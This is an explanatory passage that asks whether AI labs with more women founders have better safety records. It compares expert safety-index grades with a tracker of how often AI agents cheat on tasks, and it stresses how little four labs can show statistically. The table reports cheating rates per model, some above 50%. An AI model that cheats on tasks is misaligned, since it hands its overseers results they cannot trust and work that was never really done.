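If women leaders made labs safer, labs with more of them should have better safety records. Two sets of scores allow a rough comparison. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, outside experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and governance. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall, or above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in early December, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

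| Lab | Women among founders | Index grade, December 2025 | Runs in which the model cheated, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 of 11 | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 1 of 7 | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google DeepMind | 0 of 3 | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0 of 12 | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The two labs with women among their founders have the best grades and the lowest rates of cheating, which is consistent with the claim that women matter. But with only four labs, those two would take the top two places by chance one time in six.

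The leadership column explains little of the variation in these results. Google's two models differ by almost 55 percentage points, more than the gap between OpenAI and xAI. The gender of the founders didn't cause that difference, since the same company made both models. A lab's approach to training, the size of the model and the time spent fixing bad behaviour could all matter more.

The choice of measure also matters. By August 2026, only one of the four prominent women OpenAI had hired for its business side was still in her original role, yet a few months later its model cheated least. Someone who counted senior executives instead of founders could use the same tracker to argue that losing women does no harm. Four ways of counting women (founders, directors, executives and technical staff) and two safety scores give eight possible comparisons, and at least one will probably look impressive.

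The scores also measure different things. Companies earn part of their index score by publishing their policies. A model that never cheats on a task could still help somebody build a weapon. Neither score covers most of the harms that concern Gebru and other ethicists.

More data would help, but there aren't enough labs to provide it. With four labs, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 before it counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of *r*, you need roughly

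*n* = (2.8 / artanh *r*)² + 3

labs, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For *r* = 0.2, which would be a larger effect than most studies of boards and teams have found, that comes to about 194. Even then, as in the studies of company boards, the women might not be the cause.
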